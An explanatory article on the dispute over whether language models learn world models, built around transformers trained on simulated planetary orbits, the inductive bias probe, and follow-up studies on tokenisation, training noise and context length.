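# Physics tests with known answers and the dispute over world models in language models

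## World models, physical laws and known answers

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, which a system uses to predict or to act. The idea is older than the field. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before committing to one. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* follows the idea from Craik, through the roboticist Rodney Brooks's rejection of it in the late 1980s, to its present revival.

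Researchers disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain world models. The question is hard to settle partly because most of what people write about has no exact answers to check a model against. In simulated physics, whoever writes the simulation knows the law that produced every number, and can score a neural network against this ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the network. Experiments that do this have become part of the debate about language models, though researchers dispute how relevant they are.

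### How the models learn, and how researchers look inside

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. This is called next-token prediction. After "The Moon orbits the", for example, a good model puts most of the probability on "Earth". Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which computes each prediction from the earlier tokens in the sequence. Tokens don't have to represent text. A researcher can divide a planet's coordinates into numbered bins and use each bin as a token, which turns an orbit into a sequence of tokens.

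Pretraining is the first and longest round of training, and it uses a broad body of data. The Llama-2 language models, for instance, were pretrained on about two trillion tokens of text. A foundation model is a pretrained model that can be adapted to many tasks, usually in one of two ways. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a new and usually small dataset. For example, a thousand film reviews marked "good" or "bad" can be enough to teach a general model to classify reviews. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Given "3 → 9, 5 → 15, 8 →", a capable model continues with 24. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) treat both methods as a single operation that turns a small dataset into a prediction function.

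Researchers look inside a network by recording its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted to predict some known quantity. For example, researchers could give a model the names of ten thousand cities, record the activations, and find the weights whose sum comes closest to each city's latitude. They could then test those weights on cities left out of the fitting.

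The usual score for a probe, or for any numerical prediction, is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect latitude probe has an R² of 1, and one that always answers with the average latitude has an R² of 0. Because R² is calculated from squared errors, it can be high even when the errors are large. At an R² of 0.9, the typical error is still about a third of the spread in the data (the square root of 0.1 is 0.32). At 0.99 it is a tenth and at 0.9999 a hundredth, which is a large difference in physics.

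### Two hypotheses about what a language model stores

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, frame the dispute as a choice between two hypotheses. The first is that language models learn a massive collection of correlations but have no coherent model of the process that generated the text. The second is that, by compressing their training data, they learn compact and coherent models of that process.

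Compression might lead a network to learn a map, because a map takes fewer numbers to store than a list of distances. A thousand towns have 499,500 distances between them. A network could store each distance as a separate fact, or it could store two coordinates per town, 2,000 numbers in all, and compute any distance from them. The coordinates form a map, which also gives distances that no text mentions. Skeptics reply that a network with billions of weights has plenty of room for separate facts, and that training doesn't require most of the distances. Low error on the training text is therefore compatible with either kind of storage.

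The difference shows up when conditions change. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls an image classifier for skin lesions that was more likely to label a photograph malignant if it contained a ruler. In the training photographs, rulers and malignant lesions went together. This correlation worked well on test photographs of the same kind, but it would be useless in a clinic that included a ruler in every photograph or in none.

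Opinion is split roughly evenly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word is learning a world model, because text is a projection of the world. Mitchell cites sceptics including Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who attribute more of the success to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, almost exactly half agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. In 2025, Quanta Magazine took the sceptical view, describing what today's systems learn as "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that may even contradict each other.

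The hypotheses can each be partly true of the same network. It might have a fairly accurate map of French towns but only loose associations about French tax law. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) suggests that many networks mix a world model with miscellaneous heuristics even within a single task. If so, whether a network has a world model can only be answered for a particular domain, and probably only as a matter of degree.

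### Three things that go by the name

The term "world model" also needs a definition, since people use it for at least three different things. Much of the dispute arises because some people find one of these in language models while others deny that the models have a different one.

The most modest kind of world model is a *state map*. The state of a domain is the set of variables that determine what can happen next, such as the pieces on a board or the positions, velocities and masses of some planets. For Vafa and colleagues, a world model consists of a set of possible states and a function that assigns each input to one of them. Two sequences of moves that end in the same board position map to the same state, so a system that follows the map should treat them alike.

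Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to the inside of a network. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its activations to a simplified representation of the world. Their definition deliberately does not require the ability to simulate the results of actions. They also do not infer a world model from accuracy alone. For example, a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but it would be odd to say that it has a model of the game.

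In robotics and reinforcement learning (training by reward), "world model" generally means a *simulator*, which takes the current state and a proposed action and returns what follows. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly defines the term as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. Commercial use is looser. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by World Labs, which builds such systems, objects to using the same name for a video model that produces gorgeous but physically impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. The essay reserves "simulator" for systems that output the state itself rather than pictures of it.

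In the most demanding sense, a world model is a *causal law*, a short rule that generates the behaviour and stays the same from case to case. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) use this sense in *From Kepler to Newton* when they call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

Jacob Andreas of MIT has proposed a scale for comparing world models, which Mitchell illustrates with the solar system. A lookup table of memorised answers is at the bottom. A printed map is above it, and a reader can use it to work out which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, which an orrery cannot. Each device is a model of the solar system, but they differ in which questions a user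 can answer with them and how much work the user must do.

### One planet, predicted twice

Kepler and Newton are the standard example of the difference between predicting well and having the law. Earth's orbit around the Sun illustrates this difference.

Johannes Kepler worked from records of planets' past positions. In NASA's summary of his first two laws, a planet's orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. With these laws, an astronomer can fit the ellipse to past positions, time the planet's travel along one part of it, and predict where the planet will be on any later date. In principle, three positions are enough to fit the ellipse if the Sun's position is known. The third law, from 1619, relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year.

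Isaac Newton's route goes through a force. Between two bodies of masses m1 and m2 at a distance r there is an attraction

F = G m1 m2 / r²

where G is a constant of nature. Let m1 be the Sun and m2 the planet. Dividing the force by the planet's own mass gives its acceleration, G m1 / r², directed at the Sun. From there the forecast proceeds in small steps. The next position is approximately twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step. Then one computes the force again at the new place and repeats. No ellipse appears anywhere in the calculation, yet the planet traces one.

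Both methods predict the orbit, but they use different information. A fitted curve needs a stretch of history, while the stepwise calculation needs only the last two positions and the Sun's mass. Liu and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two kinds of network, *Keplerian* ones that continue a fitted ellipse and *Newtonian* ones that compute a force at each moment.

Only the Newtonian method gives the force, and a circular orbit shows why. Gravity must supply the force that keeps the planet on its circle, so G m1 m2 / r² = m2 v² / r, where v is the planet's speed. The planet's mass, m2, cancels. Substituting v = 2πr / T, where T is the length of the year, gives r³ / T² = G m1 / 4π², which is Kepler's third law. OpenStax's *Satellites and Kepler's Laws* introduces the derivation with the remark that Kepler discovered what was happening and Newton discovered the cause.

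Because the planet's mass cancels, a record of its positions over time determines its acceleration but not the force on it. The Sun pulls on Earth with about 3.5 × 10²² newtons. A planet with twice Earth's mass could follow the same ellipse on the same timetable, as long as it was still tiny next to the Sun, but the Sun would pull on it with twice the force. We can calculate the acceleration from how the velocity changes along the curve. To calculate the force, we also need the planet's mass and the concept of a force, which the ellipse doesn't provide.

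If the Sun's mass suddenly increased by five per cent, the acceleration G m1 / r² would also rise by five per cent, and a planet on a circular orbit at Earth's distance would move into an ellipse with a year of about 332 days. An ellipse fitted to last year's positions has no term for the Sun's mass, so it could not be adjusted for this change. Newton's formula also applies outside astronomy. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) lists cannonballs, tides and satellite launches among the things the formula covers.

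### Where an answer key exists

Simulated orbits are the best case for testing a model because the tester knows the full state of the system and the exact law that determines how it changes. The tester can therefore calculate any derived quantity, such as a force or an energy, to any desired precision.

Othello is a board game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The rules determine the board after any sequence of moves and which moves are then legal, but not which legal move a player will choose. The answer key therefore gives the exact state of the board but does not give the next token.

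Some domains have less complete ground truth than games. Cities have latitudes, historical figures have death years, and colours have measurable positions relative to one another. A researcher can check a model against all of these, but no equation generates the locations of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark call representations of space and time ingredients of a world model, and say that these do not amount to a dynamic causal model by themselves.

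For most language, such as a divorce negotiation or a comic novel, nobody can write down the set of possible underlying states, let alone the law that moves one state to the next. Human judgement sometimes replaces the known answers. Li and colleagues discuss a network that Alec Radford's team at OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron in that network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The "state" was the reviewer's mood, and the ground truth was human labellers' judgement of the text.

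This ordering runs nearly opposite to what people use language models for.

### What would count as having learned a law

Six criteria recur in this literature:

- *Held-out prediction*: accurate answers on new cases from the same range as the training data.
- *Extrapolation outside the training range*: accurate answers when some quantity takes values that training never included.
- *Decodable state*: a simple probe recovers the true state from the network's activations.
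- *Causal use of that state*: altering the decoded state inside the network alters the output in the way the law requires.
- *One law across all cases*: a single formula fits the network's answers in every sample.
- *Quick adaptation*: a few examples suffice for a new task that depends on the same state.

They are separate because a network can meet one and fail the next. Held-out prediction is the weakest. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated fluids in which two models learned from data with gravity set to 1.0. Both predicted new cases at that setting well, with errors of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, so on held-out data alone both would have looked like good models of the fluid. At a gravity of 1.5, which was not in the training data, one model's error stayed the same and the other's rose to 1.06.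 The successful model had an advantage because it was built so that gravity multiplied one term of a learned energy, as it does in the physics.

A quantity can also be decodable from a network's activations without the network using it to make its predictions. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum and found that a linear probe could recover the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the energy component with the value from a different swing and let the network compute one step. The prediction hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in energy and the change in output was −0.01. When they attached a new output to the same activations and trained it to give the pendulum's turning point, which depends on energy, the correlation was 0.97.

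The original network did not need the pendulum's energy to predict the next state, since angle and velocity already determine it. This limits what the result shows about whether the network had learned how a pendulum moves. Even so, finding a quantity with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Liao and Cao also compared two models that both encoded the relevant quantity perfectly, by the probe's measure, but whose accuracy outside the training range differed by a factor of seven. Radford's review-writing network did use its mood neuron. It wrote positive text when the neuron was fixed at one value and negative text when it was fixed at another.

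Even a model that uses a law causally may do so over only part of the range where the law is valid. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, treat this as a separate claim from accuracy and use. They test a transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of a walking person. Under the Doppler law, the frequency shift is proportional to the walker's speed towards or away from the radar, so they rescale the speed towards the radar and check whether the predicted shift scales with it. The fastest body-level speed in training was 2.24 metres per second and the radar resolves nothing above 2.6, which leaves only about 16 per cent of headroom for testing extrapolation, a limit that simulated orbits don't have.

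The argument for quick adaptation is different. A handful of examples never determines a function, so any learner has to favour some ways of filling the gaps over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A learner that has the planets' masses, positions and velocities should favour functions of those quantities. Force has a short formula in terms of them, so the learner should need very few examples of forces to predict the rest correctly. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a transformer that could already predict planetary orbits almost perfectly.

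## A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned the Newtonian laws behind them. Vafa told MIT that the team was asking whether AI systems had moved from good predictions to world models ("have they done it so far?"), not whether they ever could. In its plain-language summary for the ICML conference of July 2025, the team wrote that foundation models are so far "not capable" of that move. Vafa's question fits the orbit experiment better than the summary's claim does, because testing one way of training a network can't show what other ways would achieve.

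### Ten million solar systems

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each has one star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass and up to ten planets on orbits of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun). The planets' masses range from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's. Planets this light hardly disturb each other or the star, so the simulation leaves those effects out.

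The simulator never computes a force. It solves Kepler's equation,

τ = E − e sin E

where τ is the share of the planet's year that has passed since its closest approach to the star, written as an angle, and e measures how stretched the ellipse is. The unknown is E, an angle that fixes the planet's place on the ellipse. For one planet and a star that stays put, Newton's law gives exactly the same positions, so it can still serve as the answer key.

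Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins. Each bin is about 2.1 million kilometres wide, five or six times the distance from Earth to the Moon. The team also tried feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers, but the predictions were worse. Half of the sequences record positions every six months and the other half every week, and a special token at the start of each sequence marks the interval. The dataset contains 20 billion tokens, or about 2,000 per solar system.

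They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token in these sequences, going through the data 25 times. Its R² was above 0.9999 on positions from solar systems outside the training set. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, its error was still about a thousand times smaller.

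### The inductive bias probe

A model could predict positions accurately with either Kepler's method or Newton's, so the team built the inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained model learns new tasks.

The tester postulates a state map φ, then generates many small datasets in which the output depends on the input only through its state and is otherwise random. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and collects its predictions for inputs whose outputs it has not seen. Since the tasks have only the state in common, a model that extrapolates from the state should, on every task, give matching answers for inputs that share a state.

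If the number of states is finite, two scores capture this. Write m(x; D) for the prediction that the model gives for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D. Then:

R-IB = the share of cases with m(x; D) = m(x′; D), over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − the share of cases with m(x; D) = m(x′; D), over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Both shares are averages over many datasets. R-IB is high if the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes inputs in different states.

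For example, suppose a lamp is initially off and each press of its one button switches it on or off. The inputs are one, two, three and four presses. The lamp is on after one or three presses and off after two or four, so the inputs fall into two states. To make a dataset consistent with this world model, one coin toss chooses the label (0 or 1) for "on" and another chooses the label for "off". A learner sees the labels for one press and two presses, then labels all four inputs.

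Suppose the coins give "on" the label 1 and "off" the label 0. A learner that keeps track of the lamp will answer 1, 0, 1, 0. A learner that copies the label of the nearest number of presses will answer 1, 0, 0, 0, because three and four are both closer to two than to one. Averaging over all four results of the two coin tosses gives these scores:

| What the learner does | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that agree | R-IB | D-IB |
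|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of the lamp | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the nearest number of presses | 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for every answer | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Two coin flips match half the time, so even a perfect learner gives "on" and "off" the same label in half of the datasets. The raw D-IB therefore can't be higher than 0.5 for a learner that uses the state. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores in both columns so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

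The bottom two rows show why the probe needs two scores. A learner that ignores its input gets a perfect score for respecting state, and a learner that answers at random gets a perfect score for distinguishing states. Neither score checks whether an answer is right, because the probe measures which inputs the learner treats alike. A learner that kept track of the lamp but swapped every label would still score 1 on both.

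### From equal states to nearby states

Orbits need a more general version, because two planets practically never have exactly the same position, velocity and masses. Here the test compares distances. For any two inputs, the tester measures how far apart the model's predictions are, averaged over the datasets:

I(x, x′) = −average over D of [m(x; D) − m(x′; D)]²

This quantity is zero if the model always gives the two inputs the same answer, and more negative the more the answers differ. (The full definition allows other error measures, and allows a simple function to translate one prediction into the other. For orbits the team used squared error and no translation.)

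The tester then repeats the procedure for an oracle, a predictor that receives the true state as input and learns from the same small datasets. Plotting the model's distances against the oracle's gives a calibration curve. If the model extrapolates from the state as the oracle does, the distances match and the curve follows the 45-degree line. A flat line would mean that how similarly the model treats two orbits is unrelated to their states.

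For the orbit transformer, the state at each moment is six numbers that give the masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. For each dataset, they drew 50 random sets of weights for the six numbers and kept the set whose weighted sum best preserved which states are close together and which are far apart. That weighted sum was the output the transformer had to learn. The task is easy given the state, because six suitable examples are enough to solve for the six weights.

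The team fine-tuned the transformer separately on each dataset, took 2,000 inputs, and sorted pairs of them into 20 bins by the distance between the oracle's predictions. The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. The results were similar whether the oracle was a linear formula or a small neural network.

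### Forces from a handful of labels

Because random weighted sums are abstract, the team also tried a task that a physicist would recognise. They gave the transformer the true force vector at 1 per cent of the time steps for each of the eight planets in our solar system, and fine-tuned it to predict the rest. Each planet had a thousand time steps, so the transformer was given about ten forces per planet.

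Under Newton's law, the force on a planet always points at the Sun, which sits at the origin, and its size falls with the square of the distance. The team divided the forces along each orbit by the largest one, which removes both masses. Mercury, for example, is about 0.31 AU from the Sun at its closest and 0.47 AU at its farthest, so the scaled force on it should vary between 1 and about 0.43. The scaled force can be calculated from the planet's current position, which the transformer gets as input, and one constant per planet.

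The transformer's predictions were still bad. The oracle in this case was very simple. For each unlabelled moment, it found the two labelled moments with the most similar true states and predicted from those. Its force vectors closely matched Newton's, so about ten labels per planet were enough for a predictor that had the right variables.

### Five samples, five formulas

Poor predictions could still roughly follow the right law. To check, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer again, this time on only the size of the force and on a much larger set of 10,000 solar systems, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. The search could combine the distance r and the two masses using addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and reciprocals, so the correct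 law was among the formulas it could find.

They made the test fairly gentle. Each of the 1,000 test systems contributed two labelled moments to the training set, and the team scored only the 5,000 test moments whose states were most similar to states in training. From these they drew five random samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies, and ran the search on each. With m for the planet's mass and M for the star's, the correct answer is F ∝ mM / r². The search returned these formulas:

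| Sample | Formula fitted to the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + M) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(M))) |

None of these is anywhere near gravity. Three of the five don't contain the distance at all, and none contains both masses. When the team applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law in all five samples. So the search itself works, and 1,000 points are enough for it. (Three commercial language models, which the team tested on a similar task through prompts alone, did not produce the correct law either.)

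The five different formulas are the experiment's most quoted result, but they don't show that the network contains five rival theories of gravity. Vafa and his co-authors conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples are random draws from the same test set, so the network can't have switched laws between samples. It is more likely that no short formula fits the predictions well and the search settles on a different bad fit each time, though that is still a failure to apply one law everywhere.

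The oracle check is also limited, because the oracle's predictions were almost exact. The search easily found the inverse-square law in them, but the check does not show whether it would do so in predictions that followed the law with, say, 20 per cent random error. The search could conceivably produce a nonsensical formula for a network that had learned a rough version of the law, although probably not one that leaves out the distance.

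### Masses that leave no trace

The oracle also has the seemingly unfair advantage of being given the masses, while the transformer has to infer them from the positions.

A star's mass can be calculated from a planet's orbit. By Kepler's third law, a planet that circles at 1 AU in one year must have a star of one solar mass, and a planet that does it in half a year must have a star of four solar masses. The planet's own mass can't be calculated this way, because it cancels out and doesn't affect the orbit. Since the planets' masses in the training data vary by a factor of 10,000, no one could determine the size of the force from one of these trajectories.

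This objection weakens the force tests less than one might expect. In the test with force vectors, dividing by the largest force removed the masses. In the test with force sizes, the two labelled moments from each test system determine the product of the masses, and only the distance changes along the orbit. Vafa and colleagues give this as their reason for adding the two labels. The objection applies more strongly to the 100 small datasets, because there the transformer had to extrapolate to orbits for which it had no labels, and the planet's mass was one of the six numbers in the state.

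The team addressed this in a second experiment. They trained a new transformer on 10 million two-body systems, with each body's mass between 0.0001 and 0.01 of the Sun's, and recorded positions relative to the common centre of mass. Both bodies visibly move, and the heavier one stays closer to the centre. The ratio of their distances gives the ratio of their masses, and Kepler's third law gives the sum, so in principle the recorded positions determine both masses. The results were nearly identical to the original ones.

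They also made the probe easier by giving the transformer two labelled points on every trajectory and asking only for the rest of that trajectory. Its calibration curve was still far from the oracle's line. Symbolic regression on the predicted forces now gave F ∝ m1 / exp(r), where m1 is the mass of one of the bodies. This is a little closer to the correct law because the force grows with a mass and shrinks with distance, but it shrinks at the wrong rate. If r is in astronomical units, going from 10 to 20 AU should cut the force to a quarter, but this formula cuts it to about one part in 22,000.

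So hidden masses probably don't explain the failure.

### The choice of target functions

Another objection concerns the list of six numbers. The probe can only compare a learner's inductive bias with a world model the tester has written down in advance. Vafa and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. It matters more for orbits than for the lamp.

In the finite version of the probe, only the grouping of inputs matters, so calling the lamp's states "A" and "B" instead of "on" and "off" changes nothing. In the continuous version, the description of the state also matters, because the test depends on distances and on which functions count as simple. Suppose a network stores an orbit as the size, stretch and direction of an ellipse, plus the planet's progress along it. Together with the star's mass, these numbers contain exactly the same information as position and velocity. But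 a weighted sum of positions and velocities is no longer a simple function in this description. On a circular orbit, for example, the sideways velocity is proportional to the sine of the planet's progress. The network might therefore have difficulty with the 100 tasks and get a bad calibration curve without having confused any two states.

Training may have encouraged this kind of storage. In half of the sequences, consecutive positions are six months apart, and Mercury orbits the Sun twice in that time. Newton's step-by-step calculation needs steps much shorter than an orbit, so it would be useless for a planet like Mercury at that interval. A model could still calculate the planet's position from its elliptical orbit and the elapsed time.

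The force experiment is the closest the paper comes to an answer. The force depends only on the distance to the Sun, a direction and a constant, and the distance is easy to compute from either the position or the ellipse. A network with a good Keplerian description should therefore have been able to predict the force vectors after training on ten labels. This makes the force results stronger evidence than the calibration curve, even though the curve is the more general test. The network's failure also suggests a problem more basic than the choice between Kepler and Newton. Liu and colleagues trace it partly to the 7,000 bins and partly to how much of the preceding orbit the network could use.

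### What fine-tuning changes

All of these tests fine-tune the network before measuring it. Its 109 million weights can be adjusted in many ways to fit as few as 100 examples, and some of those adjustments may overwrite what the network learned in pretraining. A bad result could therefore come from the fine-tuning.

Vafa and colleagues tested how much the details of fine-tuning matter, using the board game Othello rather than orbits. The transformer's scores barely changed between 50 and 500 steps of fine-tuning, with R-IB staying at 0.70 to 0.71 and D-IB at 0.62 to 0.63. The number of examples had a much larger effect, with R-IB falling from 0.86 to 0.58 and D-IB rising from 0.36 to 0.85 as it increased from 10 to 500. Because the scores depend on the fine-tuning as well as the model, a single pair can't characterise the model alone.

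More fundamentally, they reply that they set out to measure adaptation. They study how a model learns, while a linear probe measures what information its activations contain, and they consider the reliability of such probes an open question. The pendulum network illustrates the problem, since a probe could read off an energy that the network didn't use. On this view, if the orbit transformer contains information about force but can't use it after seeing ten correct examples, it lacks what made Newton's law valuable.

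How convincing this is depends on the question. An astronomer planning to fine-tune an orbit model for a new task would learn from the experiment that it will probably go badly, whatever the reason. But finding out whether next-token prediction leads a network to represent forces requires examining the network before it is fine-tuned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) did that in a rerun of the orbit experiment. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, they argue that the network contained information about force until fine-tuning erased it.

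## The orbit experiment with different training choices

Internò and colleagues questioned how Vafa's team measured the trained network, while Liu and colleagues, a Stanford group, questioned how it was trained in an ICML 2026 paper. They accept that the original transformer didn't learn gravity and look for the cause in three choices: dividing coordinates into tokens, training only on error-free histories, and giving the network a long stretch of the past orbit as input.

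### Seven thousand unrelated bins

A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which training adjusts. In the orbit transformer, each embedding has 768 numbers, all random at first. The initial embeddings therefore don't show that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 10, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from how they follow one another in orbits.

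Liu and colleagues checked how much of this order the trained model released by Vafa and colleagues had learned. They fitted a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its embedding, and got an R² of about 0.86 for both x and y, up from about 0 before training. The typical error was still 37 per cent of the spread in the coordinates. With bins from −50 to 50 AU, this is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When the team drew a circular orbit in the probe's coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

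To find out what would give a better map, they trained much smaller transformers on a simpler task, predicting a point that swings back and forth along a line. They varied the number of bins, V, from 64 to 1,024 and the number of training tokens, D, from 6,400 to about 100,000. The share of the variance that the probe missed closely followed a formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

With 10,000 training tokens, the probe should fail to explain about 0.6 per cent of the variance if there are 100 bins and about 13 per cent if there are 1,000. With ten times as many bins, an equally good map needs about 14 times as much data. Longer embeddings helped only up to a length of about eight numbers.

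The formula doesn't extend to the original experiment. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts that the probe will fail to explain about one ten-millionth of the variance, but the probe actually failed to explain 14 per cent. Liu and colleagues also found that the gains from more data slowed when they trained with 7,000 bins on up to 100 million tokens. They suggest that more data stops helping once it covers all the bins. Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

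Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network that can't locate a planet can't compute its distance from the star, let alone the force. This goes too far, because the probe was applied only to the embeddings, where the computation starts. The same transformer predicts the next position with an R² above 0.9999, so somewhere in its later layers it must distinguish positions much more finely than the probe could. Liu and colleagues grant that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form. A poor map could still make it hard to learn a new function of distance from ten examples, as the force test required.

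### Plain numbers and noisy histories

A network that receives coordinates as plain numbers doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa's team had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues reproduced the problem on a new dataset of elliptical orbits around a fixed star, in units where the gravitational constant times the star's mass, GM, equals 1. The orbits have semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities from 0 (a circle) to 0.8. The dataset gives 100 positions for each orbit, 0.2 time units apart.

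The team gave a trained network 50 positions and had it generate the next 50, using its own earlier predictions as input. The first errors were small, but they carried into later predictions and grew quickly. The predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this drift because every prediction has to be one of a finite set of positions.

The remedy was to add random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target. This teaches the network to predict correctly from a slightly wrong history. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best. With less noise, the errors still built up, and with more, the network couldn't detect the orbit.

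Liu and colleagues then compared the two approaches, using the best number of bins for the binned models and the best noise level for the models that used plain numbers. The plain-number models had lower errors over the 50 generated positions at every size of training set. Without noise, however, they did worse than the best binned models on large training sets. That fits what Vafa's team found, since their training set was very large.

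### A hundred points or two

These changes improved the predictions but didn't lead the network to compute forces. To get it to do so, Liu and colleagues changed the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. They compared a context of 2 with a context of 100, because Newton's stepwise calculation needs only the last two positions.

They probed every layer of both networks for the size and direction of the force. They also probed for the numbers that describe the ellipse: half its length, half its width, and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach and grows with the eccentricity. They kept the best layer's score for each quantity.

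| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At context lengths in between, the scores for force fell and those for the ellipse rose steadily as the context grew.

The probe did best on the quantities that suit Kepler's method of prediction in the long-context network and Newton's in the short-context one. This crossed pattern is better evidence than any one of the four scores, because both networks had enough information to work out both sets of quantities. With GM fixed at 1, the planet's current position determines the force, and two positions a known time apart are in practice enough to determine the ellipse.

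The Keplerian network also predicted better over long horizons, even though the other network encoded the force better. At a distance of 1 from the star, gravity shifts the planet by only about 0.04 in one time step. If the two latest positions have independent errors of 0.01 each, extending them in a straight line gives an error of about 0.022, more than half the shift from gravity. A network that fits a curve to a hundred positions can average out such errors.

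Ziming Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, takes this to mean that world models are not unique. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and when a network has only one task, several models may do it equally well. Liu suggests adding tasks where fitting ellipses fails, such as predicting chaotic motion. Liu also advises against a hard limit on context in practical systems like video generators, which need to stay consistent over long stretches. Instead, Liu proposes letting only some parts of the network look at the immediate past.

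According to the post, the original transformer had learned Kepler's laws, though Liu admits to glossing over the details of tokenisation. The paper's evidence is narrower, because the ellipse scores come from new networks trained on plain numbers with a single time interval. The measurement on Vafa's released model covered its map of the bins, which was poor.

The new dataset is also easier for the two-point network, because GM is always 1 and the last two positions therefore determine the next one. In Vafa's data the star's mass varied by a factor of ten, and a planet with the same two positions would move differently around a heavier star. A network would need at least a third position to work out the mass, so with a context of 2 it couldn't have predicted those orbits accurately, whatever it had learned about gravity.

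### How much physics the researchers supplied

Liu and colleagues describe their changes as general assumptions that contain little knowledge of the law. That description is fair for smoothness and noise. The context of 2 is a stronger hint. It is right only if the law relates acceleration to position, and the researchers chose it because they knew that Newton's law does.

It is still a much weaker hint than some earlier methods used. In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2023), Lemos and colleagues trained a graph network on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, planets and large moons. The network represents each body as a node and each pair's interaction as a link. They built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other). They also required the law of force to be the same in every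 place and direction. The network had to learn the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance. Symbolic regression on the learned force then returned Newton's law of gravitation.

That result showed that a neural network can recover gravity from real data, but the network's design already included a part for representing a force. A transformer trained to predict positions has no such part, so researchers have to search its activations for the force and decide what finding it there would mean.

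### What two points already give away

Finding the force in a two-point network may mean less than the score of 0.999 suggests, because accurate prediction from two points already requires something close to the force. With no force, as Liu notes in *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, the next position is twice the present one minus the previous one. Dividing any departure from this by the time step squared gives an estimate of the acceleration, or the force per unit of the planet's mass:

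acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × present + previous) / (time step)²

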